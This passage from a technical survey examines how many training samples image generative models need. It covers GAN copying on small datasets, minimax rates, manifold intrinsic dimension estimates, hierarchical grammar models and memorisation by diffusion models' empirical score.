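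Support sizes from different studies should also be compared with care. *High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) reports a support three times the size of the training set, against 0.8 times for DCGAN. But that training set had only 20,000 faces, so the support was about 60,000, which is smaller than DCGAN's in absolute terms. The study also used a different criterion, counting faces as the same when a face-recognition network matched them.

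### When GANs copy

Researchers had generally found that GANs trained in the normal way did not copy their training data. In *When Do GANs Replicate?*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed that GANs do copy when the dataset is small enough. They trained two leading GANs, BigGAN and StyleGAN2, with their original training procedures on random subsets of three datasets: 200 to 8,000 faces, 1,000 to 8,189 flowers, and 200 to 30,000 bedrooms. They generated 1,024 images from each trained model, found the nearest training image to each by pixel distance, and counted the generated image as a copy if that distance was below a threshold. Pixel distance misses copies that have shifted by a few pixels, so it is a conservative test for copying.

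With small subsets, many outputs were almost exact copies of training images. For 1,000 flower images and a fairly loose threshold for what counts as a copy, the study's supplement, *When does GAN replicate?* (2021), reports copying rates of 90% for BigGAN and 63% for StyleGAN2. The rates fell as n grew, for both GANs and all three datasets.

Feng and colleagues fitted this fall in two steps. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of each subset from the distances between neighbouring images, and found that copying decreased exponentially with it. The estimate itself grew with the logarithm of n. For bedrooms it rose from 15 at 200 images to 34 at 30,000, or by about 8.6 for every tenfold increase. Combining the two steps gives

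copying rate ∝ n^(−γ),

with a different positive γ for each GAN and dataset. The paper describes this as exponential decay in dataset size, but its own formula is a power law, which falls much more slowly.

The curves fit well, with R² between 0.86 and 1.00, but each has three adjustable parameters and at most five data points, so the good fit is weak evidence. A better test was to predict a curve from its smallest subset alone, taking the other parameters from the other experiments. The median error in the copying rate was about 4.6 percentage points. Predicting the n needed for a desired copying rate was less reliable. The typical error was about 1,600 images, but for BigGAN on bedrooms it was nearly 15 million, because the curve is almost flat where copying is rare.

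Handwritten digits didn't follow the pattern. Both GANs still produced matches when trained on the full dataset, which the supplement attributes to the simplicity of the images. The test may be partly responsible, since a new digit could lie very close to one of the 60,000 existing digits.

People rated the generated images on a five-point scale. In three of the six combinations, ratings were high while the GAN copied its training images, fell at intermediate n as copying declined, and rose again with more data. The other three showed only part of this pattern. At intermediate n, a GAN seems to have more images than it can copy but not yet enough to learn from.

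Small datasets don't always lead to copying, either. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) trained GANs on mixtures of three Gaussians in 1,024 dimensions. With fewer samples, the results got worse and the outputs lay farther from the training set. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aila and colleagues (2020) found that with small image datasets, the discriminator overfits and training diverges. They randomly altered the images shown to the discriminator and adjusted the amount of alteration during training. This often matched StyleGAN2's results with a tenth of the images, and a few thousand images were enough for good results on several datasets. The number of images a GAN needs therefore depends heavily on how its discriminator is trained.

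### Minimax rates between TV and weaker distances

Liang (2018), in *How Well Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Distributions*, worked out exactly how the worst-case rate depends on the distance. Let p have smoothness s, as before, and let F contain the functions with β derivatives of bounded size. The best possible error is then of order

n^(−(s+β)/(2s+d)) or n^(−1/2), whichever is larger.

Setting β = 0 gives the TV rate and β = 1 the Wasserstein-1 rate. The ripples from the lower bound explain why the rate depends on β. Each has width h and height h^s. A test function with β bounded derivatives responds to only about a fraction h^β of each ripple, because the function barely varies over that width, so the measured error is h^(s+β).

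For a 32-by-32 image with s = 1, the number of samples for an error of 0.1 changes enormously (constants ignored):

| Smoothness β of the test functions | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 0 (TV) | 10^1026 |
| 1 (Wasserstein-1) | 10^513 |
| 9 | 10^103 |
| 100 | 10^10 |
| 512 or more | 100 |

Once β reaches d/2, the dimension disappears from the rate. But test functions with 512 bounded derivatives can detect only very broad differences between distributions, which makes the task easy enough for a hundred samples to suffice. Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Adversarial Losses*, obtained the same improvement over Liang's original upper bound.

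Liang also found that a GAN should compare its outputs with a smoothed version of the training set, which gives the optimal rate. With the raw training set, the guaranteed rate is only n^(−β/d), and the bound falls no lower than about n^(−1/2). For β = 1, n^(−β/d) is also the rate for returning training images. One way to smooth the training set is to add Gaussian noise to the images during training, as some GANs already did.

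Even a small discriminator can guarantee a small TV error under conditions given by Liang. The discriminator must be able to closely approximate the log of the ratio between the true density p and the density of any distribution the generator can produce, and the generator must be able to come close to p. If the generator can also supply unlimited samples, about P/ε⁴ training samples are enough for a TV error of ε, where P roughly measures the discriminator's complexity. Like the polynomial bound for diffusion models, this bound avoids an exponential number of samples through an assumption about what networks can represent. It also assumes that training finds the optimum. Yang and E (2021) noted in *Generalization and Memorization* that dimension-independent guarantees for trained GANs covered only restricted generators, such as linear maps and one-layer networks.

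Without a condition like Liang's, even unlimited data may not help. Yang, Li and Wang (2021), in *On the capacity of deep generative networks for approximating distributions*, note that a small Wasserstein distance forces the neural net distance to be small if the discriminators have bounded slope. But a small neural net distance does not force a small Wasserstein distance, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) showed using cryptography in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random string, even though the generator can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible long strings. If a standard kind of pseudorandom generator exists, then for many target distributions there are small, shallow networks whose output no polynomial-size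 discriminator can distinguish from the target, yet whose Wasserstein distance from it stays above a constant. Making the discriminator moderately larger would not solve the problem. The theorem proves that such networks exist, but not that GAN training finds them.

Minimax rates also can't explain why diffusion models have overtaken GANs, because both attain them. Goyal and Póczos (2026), in *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning*, suspect that the difference lies in how well training finds the optimum. They also propose keeping a strong distance but replacing the worst-case error with an average over a prior, a probability distribution over the possible p in which a smooth density and its rippled variants are not all equally likely. If the prior is sparse enough, the average TV error can fall as n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, in any dimension. However, the constant may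 still grow with d, and the method requires knowing the prior, which is unknown for photographs.

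## Structure in the data that reduces the number of samples

The worst-case bounds cover densities that fluctuate independently in every cell of the cube, which is implausible for photographs. To predict that a model needs anywhere near 100,000 samples to learn a distribution of faces, a theory has to assume more about images than smoothness. Most attempts start from one of two ideas. One is that images vary in only a few ways, so they occupy a low-dimensional part of the space of possible images. The other is that images consist of parts made of smaller parts, combined according to a limited set of rules.

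### The manifold hypothesis

*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) includes a set of 698 pictures of a sculpted face, each 64 by 64 pixels. Only the camera position and the lighting change, so three numbers, two for the camera and one for the light, determine all 4,096 pixel values in a picture. The pictures therefore lie on a curved three-dimensional surface inside a 4,096-dimensional space.

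Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold. Near any of its points, a k-dimensional manifold looks like flat k-dimensional space, just as the Earth's surface looks flat to someone standing on it. The manifold hypothesis is that real high-dimensional data lie on or near a manifold whose dimension k, the intrinsic dimension, is far below d. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) points out that k is a property of the underlying distribution, not of a dataset. A curve that winds enough can pass through any finite set of images, and a curve has dimension 1 whatever the value of k.

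Under the manifold hypothesis, TV and KL divergence stop being useful. If the model's manifold differs even slightly from the true one, the two distributions share no outcomes, so the TV is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite. The theorems therefore use Wasserstein-1 distance.

It's easiest to see why k can replace d when the manifold is flat. Suppose the data lie on a k-dimensional flat subspace, and let proj(y) be the point of the subspace nearest to a noisy image y. The score then splits into two parts:

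score at y = −(y − proj(y))/σ² + (score of the noised data within the subspace).

The first part points from y straight back to the subspace. It involves no density, and a handful of samples is enough to find a flat subspace. The second part is the score of a k-dimensional distribution, so estimating it is a k-dimensional problem regardless of how many pixels the images have. *Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions* (Wu and Cai, 2026) builds its estimator on this split.

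On a curved manifold, the direction back to the data changes from place to place, and the model has to learn it. Tang and Yang (2024), in *Adaptivity of Diffusion Models to Manifold Structures*, proved that diffusion models can do this at no cost in the rate. Up to logarithmic factors, their Wasserstein-1 error is the larger of

n^(−1/2) and n^(−(s+1)/(2s+k)),

which is the best possible. For k above 2 the second term is the larger, and it is the rate of Oko and colleagues with k in place of d. Nobody has to tell the model where the manifold is, or estimate it separately. The theorem does make some demands on the data:

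- The manifold is smooth, has finite extent and has no edge. (A lamp that moves between two end positions already breaks this condition.)
- Its reach stays above a positive constant. The reach is the distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the manifold. A sphere's reach is its radius, and a sheet that folds back until it almost touches itself has a reach near zero.
- The density along the manifold has smoothness s, which must be at least one less than the smoothness of the manifold itself, and it never falls below a positive constant.

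Like the theorem of Oko and colleagues, Tang and Yang's result requires training to find the lowest loss within a suitable class of networks. Tang and Yang let the size of the network vary with the noise level and construct networks that approximate the projection onto the manifold piece by piece.

### What remains of the number of pixels

The exponent in Tang and Yang's rate doesn't contain d, but the constant in front of it does. Azangulov, Rousseau and Deligiannidis (2024), in *Convergence of Diffusion Models Under the Manifold Hypothesis in High-Dimensions*, give the full bound as

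d^(s+k/2) × n^(−(s+1)/(2s+k)).

For small colour photographs, where d = 3,072, the extra factor is about 10^42 if k = 20 and s = 2. Cancelling it would require about 10^335 times as many samples. A bound like this can't explain why diffusion models work on images, even though its exponent is optimal.

Azangulov and colleagues removed the factor. In their result, d enters only through logarithms, as long as log d grows no faster than log n. This is possible because denoising an image only requires comparing candidate clean images on the manifold. Gaussian noise in d dimensions moves an image by about σ√d, but the comparison between two candidates depends only on the noise along the line joining them, which has size σ whatever d is. They bound the largest such component over the whole manifold, and the bound depends on k. They then approximate the manifold by n curved patches, each lying in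 a subspace of only about log n dimensions, so that a network of reasonable size can represent the score.

Both theorems require a density that stays above a positive constant, which rules out well-separated clusters joined by regions where data are rare. Photographs of trucks and photographs of cats plausibly form such clusters. Wu and Cai allow for this by assuming a union of flat subspaces, one for each kind of data, with dimensions up to k. Within each subspace the distribution needs light tails, and no subspace may have a negligible share of the probability. They assume no smoothness and no minimum density. For k above 2, the number of samples needed for a Wasserstein-1 error of ε is then about

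ε^(−k),

up to logarithmic factors. Their estimator first finds the subspaces and then smooths the data within each one. They describe it as a device for the proof and not a substitute for a neural network.

No method can improve on ε^(−k) samples under such weak assumptions, and a model can match that rate just by returning its training images. The earlier argument with balls still applies, except that the volume of a ball of radius r on a k-dimensional set grows as r^k. The training set therefore approaches the true distribution at the rate n^(−1/k), and ε^(−k) samples bring it within ε. Dahal, Havrilla and colleagues (2023), in *On Deep Generative Models for Approximation and Estimation of Distributions on Manifolds*, proved nearly the same rate for networks that turn random noise into images in one pass, as a GAN's generator does. Such rates explain how a model can do without exponentially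 many samples in d, but not how it can do better than copying, which also requires some smoothness.

### The rates with numbers in them

To turn the rates into predictions, we need k for real images. Most estimates come from the distances between neighbouring images. In k dimensions, the number of images within a distance r of a given image grows as r^k, so if doubling r gives eight times as many neighbours, k is about 3. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applied a maximum-likelihood version of this idea to standard datasets, using each image's nearest 3, 5, 10 or 20 neighbours. The estimates tended to rise with the number of neighbours used.

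The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their estimates for a Wasserstein-1 error of ε = 0.1, with images scaled so that typical distances between them are about 1. The calculations ignore constants and logarithms. With smoothness s, the required number of samples is ε^(−(2s+k)/(s+1)).

| Dataset | Estimated k | Samples needed without smoothness | Smoothness s at which 100,000 samples are enough |
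|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7–13 | 10^7–10^13 | 0.7–2.7 |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 9–26 | 10^9–10^26 | 1.3–7 |
| CIFAR-10 (small object photographs) | 13–26 | 10^13–10^26 | 2.7–7 |
| MS-COCO (everyday scenes) | 22–37 | 10^22–10^37 | 5.7–10.7 |
| ImageNet (varied photographs) | 26–43 | 10^26–10^43 | 7–12.7 |

For CIFAR-10, Dahal and colleagues put the requirement without the manifold hypothesis at 10^3072 samples, and the hypothesis lowers it to at most 10^26. This reduction is still not enough. With k = 43, a model without smoothness needs 10^43 images, 10^38 times the 100,000 faces. Going from one image to 100,000 would lower the error by only 23%.

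The exponential dependence on dimension remains because the lower bound also applies on the manifold, with h^(−k) rippled cells instead of h^(−d). The manifold hypothesis reduces the number of cells but does not imply that the density in one cell is related to the density in another.

A smoothness s of about 13 would reduce the requirement for k = 43 to 100,000 samples, but that value is chosen to give the right answer. The density along the manifold would need 13 well-behaved derivatives, and the manifold would need 14. Ignoring constants is also much riskier here than it looks, because they depend on s, k, the reach and the range of the density, and in Tang and Yang's bound the constant grows with s.

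Goyal and Póczos ran a similar test with more favourable numbers, using a lower estimate for ImageNet (k = 19) and a smoothness of 2. A model would then need more than 10^11 times as much data to reduce the TV error tenfold, and about 46 million times as much to reduce the Wasserstein-1 error tenfold.

Some direct evidence that k matters and d doesn't comes from classifiers rather than generative models. Pope and colleagues had a GAN generate pictures of two dog breeds while allowing only 16, 32, 64 or 128 of its random inputs to vary. The more inputs varied, the more pictures a classifier needed to tell the breeds apart with a given accuracy. Enlarging the pictures, which raises d but not k, made almost no difference. Real datasets with higher estimated intrinsic dimension mostly needed more samples too, but some of the curves crossed, and the gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 was smaller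 than expected from their estimated dimensions. Intrinsic dimension is therefore one of several influences on the number of samples needed.

### How well anyone knows the intrinsic dimension

The smoothness requirements in the table are easier to meet for faces than for ImageNet. If k = 9, the low end of the estimates, 100,000 faces would be enough with a smoothness of 1.3, which most statisticians would accept. If k = 26, the required smoothness is 7. Whether the manifold hypothesis explains the face networks therefore depends heavily on k, and the estimates of k are poor.

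Most of the evidence against Pope and colleagues' dimension estimates comes from their own paper. When they generated 10,000 images of dogs by varying 128 of the GAN's inputs, the estimates were between 20 and 32. Varying 64 inputs gave nearly the same estimates. The number of inputs is only an upper limit on k, so the images may have had fewer than 128 dimensions. The team also added random noise with 2,560 independent components to CIFAR-10, which guarantees a dimension of at least 2,560, but the estimates rose only to between 136 and 197.

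*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found the same bias in a more controlled test, using 5,000 points spread evenly through a ball of known dimension. Both neighbour-based estimators it tested gave values that were too low, and the shortfall grew with the true dimension. The number of surrounding dimensions had little effect on the estimates.

This bias makes sense because the method needs close neighbours, and a modest dataset in many dimensions has none. An estimate with this bias should rise as the dataset grows, as it did for the bedroom images of Feng and colleagues. The ImageNet estimate of 43 could therefore reflect the dataset's size as much as the variety of photographs.

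Other estimators disagree with these and with each other. For CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues obtained dimensions of 7, 11, 21 and 96 from four methods, one of which gave handwritten digits a higher dimension than CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of a hundred kinds of object. On images of the single digit 1, the eight methods in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* gave estimates from 8 to 85. With ε = 0.1 and no smoothness, those dimensions would require 10^8 and 10^85 samples. For the sculpted face, whose dimension should be 3, the estimates ranged from 3.5 to 26.

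*Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) introduced another way to measure k, using a diffusion model. At low noise, the score points mostly straight back to the manifold. The method adds many small random disturbances to an image, collects the scores, and counts the independent directions among them. This count should equal d − k, the number of directions that lead off the manifold. The resulting estimates of k are usually much higher than those from neighbour distances. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites estimates of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and considers the earlier neighbour-based values severe underestimates. But *Energy Matching* (2025) objects that diffusion models never learn the score at zero noise, which makes these estimates unreliable on the manifold itself.

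If the higher estimates of k are right, the manifold hypothesis explains even less. With k = 152, learning handwritten nines from 100,000 samples would require a smoothness of 49. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Generative Models*, call estimating k an almost insurmountable problem.

A dataset may also have no single intrinsic dimension k. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) found clearly different dimensions for different classes within the same dataset. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) therefore uses a local intrinsic dimension, which allows the data to lie on several manifolds and assigns each image the dimension of the manifold it belongs to.

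Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, question whether photographs lie on low-dimensional manifolds. They trained a network to compute the probability density of 64-by-64 ImageNet images at every noise level and examined the density around individual images. The distribution's local dimensionality varied greatly with image content and neighbourhood size. Around some images the distribution spread in every direction over a non-negligible distance, while around others it stayed low-dimensional even at scales finer than the steps between adjacent brightness values.

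The dimension measured for a dataset depends on the scale of measurement. A sheet of paper looks two-dimensional from across the room and three-dimensional under a microscope. Similarly, camera sensor noise spreads photographs slightly in all d directions. Dahal and colleagues show that noise with total variance V adds at most 2√V to the Wasserstein error, so a small spread has a limited effect on the theory's guarantees. But the rates in k don't cover a neighbourhood that is both large and full-dimensional.

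### Independent parts

Even an exact value of k would be a poor guide to the number of samples needed for images with many independent parts. Suppose a picture shows 50 marbles on a table, each free to move in two directions. Its intrinsic dimension is 100, so the manifold rate without smoothness gives ε^(−100) samples. A learner that could learn how one marble varies and apply that to the rest would need far fewer. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) states that independence between variables works against the manifold hypothesis, because independent variables don't restrict each other to a lower-dimensional set. It proposes instead that distant pixels are nearly independent once we know the pixels between them, which would let a model work with image patches rather than whole images.

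Distant parts of a photograph can still depend on each other. An eye on the left of a face makes an eye on the right very likely. We need a description that lets parts vary separately while still belonging to a larger whole.

### A grammar that generates data

Linguists use grammars to break a sentence into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, a noun phrase into an article and a noun, and so on down to words. Cagnetta and colleagues (2024) introduced the random hierarchy model, an artificial grammar simple enough to analyse. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) used it to work out how many samples a diffusion model needs, in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*.

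To generate a sequence, the model starts with one symbol at the top of a tree, chosen from v possibilities. It follows a rule to replace that symbol with a string of b symbols from the level below. It then replaces each of those with b symbols from the next level, and continues for L levels. The bottom level is the data, with d = b^L visible symbols, or tokens. Every symbol has m different rules, all equally likely, and the m strings they produce are called synonyms. No two symbols can produce the same string, so anyone who knows the rules can reconstruct the tree from the data. The rules are chosen at random once and then stay fixed.

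For example, let v = 16, m = 4, b = 2 and L = 10. Each sequence then has 1,024 tokens, as many as a 32-by-32 image has pixels. Generating one takes 1,023 choices of rule, so there are about 10^617 possible sequences. A method that treated them as unrelated outcomes would need more samples than that. But the distribution follows from 640 rules, 64 for each level, and a model that learns the rules needs to see only a tiny fraction of the sequences.

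### Learning the rules level by level

Suppose the noise has changed only the first token, and the denoiser must guess the original from the other 1,023. Replacing a distant string with a synonym leaves the hidden symbol above it the same, so it doesn't affect the probabilities for the first token. The best guess therefore depends only on the (b − 1)L hidden symbols that branch off the path from the first token to the top of the tree, which is 10 symbols in the example. This spares the denoiser from treating every combination of the other tokens separately, which would be infeasible.

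The model can learn which strings are synonyms from their correlations with tokens elsewhere, because strings that stand for the same hidden symbol have exactly the same correlations. Once it has grouped strings this way, it can replace each group with one symbol, which gives it a shorter sequence with the same kind of structure. It can then repeat the process one level up. Favero and colleagues compare this to word2vec, an older method that represents words by the words around them.

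The number of samples follows from asking when a correlation becomes visible above the sampling noise. Consider a token and a string of hidden symbols whose lowest common ancestor is at level ℓ. The token has v possible values and the string has vm, which makes v²m combinations. Each combination occurs in about n/(v²m) of the samples, so the random error in its measured frequency is about

1/√(v²mn).

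Favero and colleagues calculate the typical size of the true correlation, for large v and m, as

1/√(v³m^(ℓ+2)).

It shrinks with each level, because every additional choice of rule between the two places blurs their connection. Setting the two expressions equal gives

n ≈ v·m^(ℓ+1).

Rules at the lowest level are an exception. The valid strings there have no inner structure and the model simply memorises them, which takes about vm samples. In the example, the first level takes about 64 samples, the second 1,000 and the third 4,000. Each further level takes four times as many, and the tenth takes 67 million. (Four is not a large m, and the formula leaves out constants, so these are only rough figures.)

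The requirement for the whole grammar is exponential in the number of levels. But the number of levels grows only as the logarithm of the data's length, because L = log d / log b. Substituting this gives

m^(L+1) = m·d^(log m / log b),

which is polynomial in d. With m = 4 and b = 2, it grows as d². The power depends strongly on how many ways there are to express the same thing: with m = 8 it is d³, and the example then needs about 10^11 samples. A polynomial bound isn't automatically a small one.

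### Does a trained network do this?

The calculation shows when the information becomes available in the data. Favero and colleagues assume that a network learns a rule as soon as the relevant correlation is detectable. They prove this only for a much simpler case, a linear model after one step of training, and test it on real networks.

Favero and colleagues trained diffusion models on different numbers of sequences from the same grammar, generated 1,024 new sequences from each model, and measured what fraction obeyed the rules at each level. Because the networks were large enough to memorise their training data, they stopped training when the error on unseen data stopped falling. Models trained on few samples obeyed only the lowest-level rules. With more samples, the models learned the higher-level rules in order, at roughly the predicted numbers of samples. Models trained on intermediate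 numbers of samples produced sequences that were correct locally but made no sense as a whole.

In experiments with two-level grammars, the number of samples a network needed before half of its output obeyed the top-level rules grew as m³, in line with the formula. The number grew in the same way for a simple program that only measures correlations and groups strings by them.

This is good evidence that networks can avoid exponential growth in the number of samples on data of this kind. The networks' filters made the test easier because they covered exactly b symbols at a time and moved in steps of b, matching the tree that generated the data, though Favero and colleagues expect other sufficiently deep networks to behave the same way. The test was also easier because the fraction of rule-abiding sequences measures fidelity but not diversity, so a model that repeated one correct sequence would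 get a perfect score. To guard against this, Favero and colleagues checked for memorisation and measured correlations across the generated sequences. With about 100,000 training samples, the correlations approached the theoretical values at all distances.

In the text experiment, a diffusion model with 165 million parameters was trained for one pass through OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about 10 billion tokens. Copies saved during training were used to generate text and measure how strongly tokens at various distances depended on each other. Until the model had seen about 70 million tokens, the tokens it generated were effectively unrelated. With more training, the correlations extended over longer and longer distances. At a billion tokens, the model formed words and short phrases correctly but not coherent sentences.

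The image experiment used a 120-million-parameter network trained on 64-by-64 ImageNet photographs. Generated and real images were compared through the layers of a classifier, whose early layers respond to local detail such as texture and whose deep layers respond to whole objects. The statistics of generated and real images matched first in the early layers, then in progressively deeper ones.

Both results fit the theory, but they are weaker tests of it than the grammar experiments. Favero and colleagues varied training time within a single run, not dataset size. During the first pass, every example is new, so a model that has trained longer has also seen more distinct samples, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Many other theories would also predict that texture comes before objects. The prediction specific to this theory, that each level multiplies the number of samples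 needed by m, can't be tested here because nobody knows m, b or L for photographs. We therefore can't calculate v·m^(L+1) for faces and check whether it is near 100,000.

The grammar is also much more regular than an image. Its parts never overlap or move, its tree always has the same shape, and its rules are all equally probable. Still, it shows that a distribution with exponentially many outcomes, far apart from each other, can be learned from a polynomial number of samples, which the manifold rates don't show.

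### Assuming that most distributions are unlikely

The sparse priors of Goyal and Póczos are an alternative that describes only which distributions are likely to occur in nature, not the data itself. Under these priors, plausible distributions form separate clusters, and a few distributions in each cluster have most of the prior probability.

They measure this with a "sparse dimension", here called κ, which is small if the prior concentrates on few distributions in this way. It has no fixed relation to the intrinsic dimension k. The average error over the prior is at least of order

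√(κ/n),

in both TV and Wasserstein-1 distance, for the hardest prior of sparse dimension κ. In TV, a matching upper bound holds up to a factor of √(log n), if the ratio of the densities of any two distributions under the prior is bounded. This is the same formula as for estimating the mean of a Gaussian with κ coordinates, so κ acts like a number of free parameters. The families of rippled densities behind the minimax bounds have an infinite sparse dimension, and the result doesn't apply to them.

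Ignoring constants, 100,000 images would give a TV error of 0.1 if κ were about 1,000 under the lower bound, or about 90 with the logarithm included. Both values are conceivable, but nobody knows κ for photographs. A network also starts without the prior, so it must get equivalent information elsewhere, such as from its architecture or training.

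## Memorisation: what the exact minimiser of the training loss does

A diffusion model that minimised its training loss exactly would generate only images from its training set, however smooth or low-dimensional the true distribution is. The minimiser has a simple formula that shows how this happens.

### The empirical score

The best denoiser returns a weighted average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy image y. During training, these come only from the training set x₁, …, xₙ, each with probability 1/n. Gaussian noise turns xᵢ into y with a density proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²), so Bayes' rule gives

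f̂(y, σ) = Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖²/2σ²).

Weights of this form are positive, add up to 1, and are called softmax weights. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, describe the calculation as a game of guessing which training image the noise was added to. Substituting f̂ into Tweedie's formula gives the empirical score, (f̂ − y)/σ².

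Suppose the training set consists of the numbers 0, 1 and 4, and the noisy observation is y = 2:

| Noise σ | Weight on 0 | Weight on 1 | Weight on 4 | Denoised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.2% | 33.7% | 33.2% | 1.663 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 99.5% | 0.2% | 1.005 |

The denoised value is close to 1.667, the average of the training set, when there is a lot of noise, and almost exactly the nearest training point when there is little. *Beyond Sample Copying* (Kaiser and Kollmann, 2026) derives the same two limits for any training set.

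Once one training point has nearly all the weight, the sampler moves the sample y straight toward it. In the deterministic sampler, lowering the noise variance by η moves y by a fraction η/(2σ²) of its distance to that point, so the distance shrinks in proportion to σ. If y = 2 when σ = 0.5 and the training point is at 1, y is about 0.1 from that point when σ = 0.05 and reaches it when σ = 0. The sampler that adds fresh noise also ends at a training point, because it exactly reverses the noising of the training set.

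### Why an exact fit is harmful here

In supervised learning, fitting the data exactly can be harmless. *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?* (2018) constructs regression estimators that pass through every noisy data point and still attain the minimax rate. Like f̂, they are weighted averages of the training data, but the weight on a data point grows without limit as the input approaches it. The prediction spikes to the recorded value at each data point and averages over many neighbours elsewhere. New inputs almost never land on the spikes, so the spikes add little to the average error.

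Training a denoiser adds fresh noise to each image again and again, so the noisy inputs eventually cover the whole space, and the loss determines the best output everywhere, including between the data points. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies this effect in a simple network by varying m, the number of noise draws per training image. With m = 1, the problem behaves like ordinary regression and overfitting can be benign, but with large m, as in practice, overfitting is harmful.

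*Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that, for any architecture, the score error can't be small on both the training set and the true distribution unless the number of training samples n grows exponentially with the dimension d.

The usual argument for early stopping, that it keeps a regression model from fitting the noise in its labels, also fails for diffusion models. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) shows that the noise left around the empirical denoiser is exponentially small in d, so there is almost none to fit. If a diffusion model generalises, it is because training has left a gap between the network and the exact minimiser.

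### The collapse onto a single image

In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) used methods from the physics of glasses to work out how much noise hides which training image a noisy image came from. They found that generation with the empirical score passes through three stages. At first the sample is essentially random noise. It then takes on the features of a broad class, such as pandas or seashores. Finally, below a certain noise level, it collapses onto one training image.

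A comparison of volumes gives the noise level of the collapse. Suppose the d pixel values are independent Gaussians with variance 1. After noising, each has variance 1 + σ², so typical noisy images fill a region whose volume is proportional to (1 + σ²)^(d/2). The noisy versions of a single training image fill a ball whose volume is proportional to (σ²)^(d/2), with the same constant. If n such balls are too few to cover the region, they hardly overlap, and a noisy training image is typically inside only one of them. One softmax weight is then close to 1. This happens when

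n < (1 + 1/σ²)^(d/2).

Hunt and colleagues' guessing game leads to the same threshold. A noisy image carries (d/2) log(1 + 1/σ²) units of information about the clean one, and identifying one of n training images takes log n units. When the noisy image carries more than log n units, the clean image is easy to identify and the model copies it.

With d = 1,024 and σ = 1, the threshold is 2^512, or about 10^154 images. With 100,000 images, the collapse happens at σ = 6.6, when the noise is still more than six times as strong as the image. The training image that the sampler will copy is therefore already determined while the sample still looks like static. Using a million images would only lower the collapse point to σ = 6.0.

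Photographs are far more structured than independent Gaussians. If the data were Gaussian on a flat k-dimensional subspace, k would replace d in the formula, because the other directions contribute the same factor to both volumes. With k = 20, 100,000 images would delay the collapse only until σ = 0.68, and delaying it until σ = 0.1 would take about 10^20 images. The number of images needed goes to infinity as σ goes to zero, so no finite dataset avoids the collapse entirely. Hunt and colleagues cite extensive experiments in which models using the full empirical score failed to generalise on data of realistic dimension.

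Biroli and colleagues tested their theory on real photographs. They ran a trained model to a chosen noise level, split the sample into two clones that continued with independent noise, and checked whether both clones ended at the same training image. The noise level at which this began to happen agreed well with a more general version of the volume argument that uses the entropy of the data. The training sets had to be small, at 200 or 2,000 images, because with more data the network could no longer represent the exact score at low noise. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) found the same three stages, with the same criteria for their boundaries, in diffusion models for discrete data.

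The collapse threshold is exponential in d, like the worst-case bounds, but it applies only to models that follow the full empirical score. A network can avoid it by learning a different function.

### Randomness in the training target is not the reason models generalise

Networks trained with this loss often learn something other than its exact minimiser. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a leading diffusion model on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10 and found no copies of them among 10,000 generated images.

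Vastola suggested in 2025 that models generalise because of randomness in the training target. The target for an input y is the one clean image that produced it. Other images could have produced a similar y, so the target equals f̂(y, σ) only on average.

*On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching* (Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which a network learns the velocity that carries noise to an image. At time t the sample is a mixture of t parts image and 1 − t parts noise, which corresponds to σ = (1 − t)/t. On CIFAR-10, the random target and its exact average pointed in nearly the same direction before t = 0.2, when σ is still above 4. After that, the target has almost no randomness. This is the same collapse as before, and it happens early because the images have 3,072 dimensions. The random phase lasted much longer on a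 two-dimensional toy dataset, so low-dimensional examples had made the explanation look more plausible than it is.

Bertrand and colleagues then removed much of the remaining randomness by replacing the single target with a weighted average over 128, 256 or 1,000 training images. The average always included the image that had produced the noisy input. FID improved slightly on both CIFAR-10 and CelebA, whether they compared the generated images with training or test images. If the randomness were responsible for generalisation, removing it should have made the models worse.

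This test is imperfect because averaging over 1,000 of 50,000 images still leaves some randomness at the start of generation, and because FID detects copying poorly. In another of their experiments, a model trained on 1,000 images reproduced its training set yet had a low FID on test images. But since the target is random for so little of the process, and reducing the randomness did no harm, this randomness is very unlikely to be the main reason these models generalise.

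They found a better explanation in the network's failure to learn the exact velocity. A network with 34 million parameters matched it closely when trained on 10 images, but less and less well as the dataset grew. Above about 3,000 images, the generated samples moved clearly away from the training set. (How this number depends on model size is a question about capacity.)

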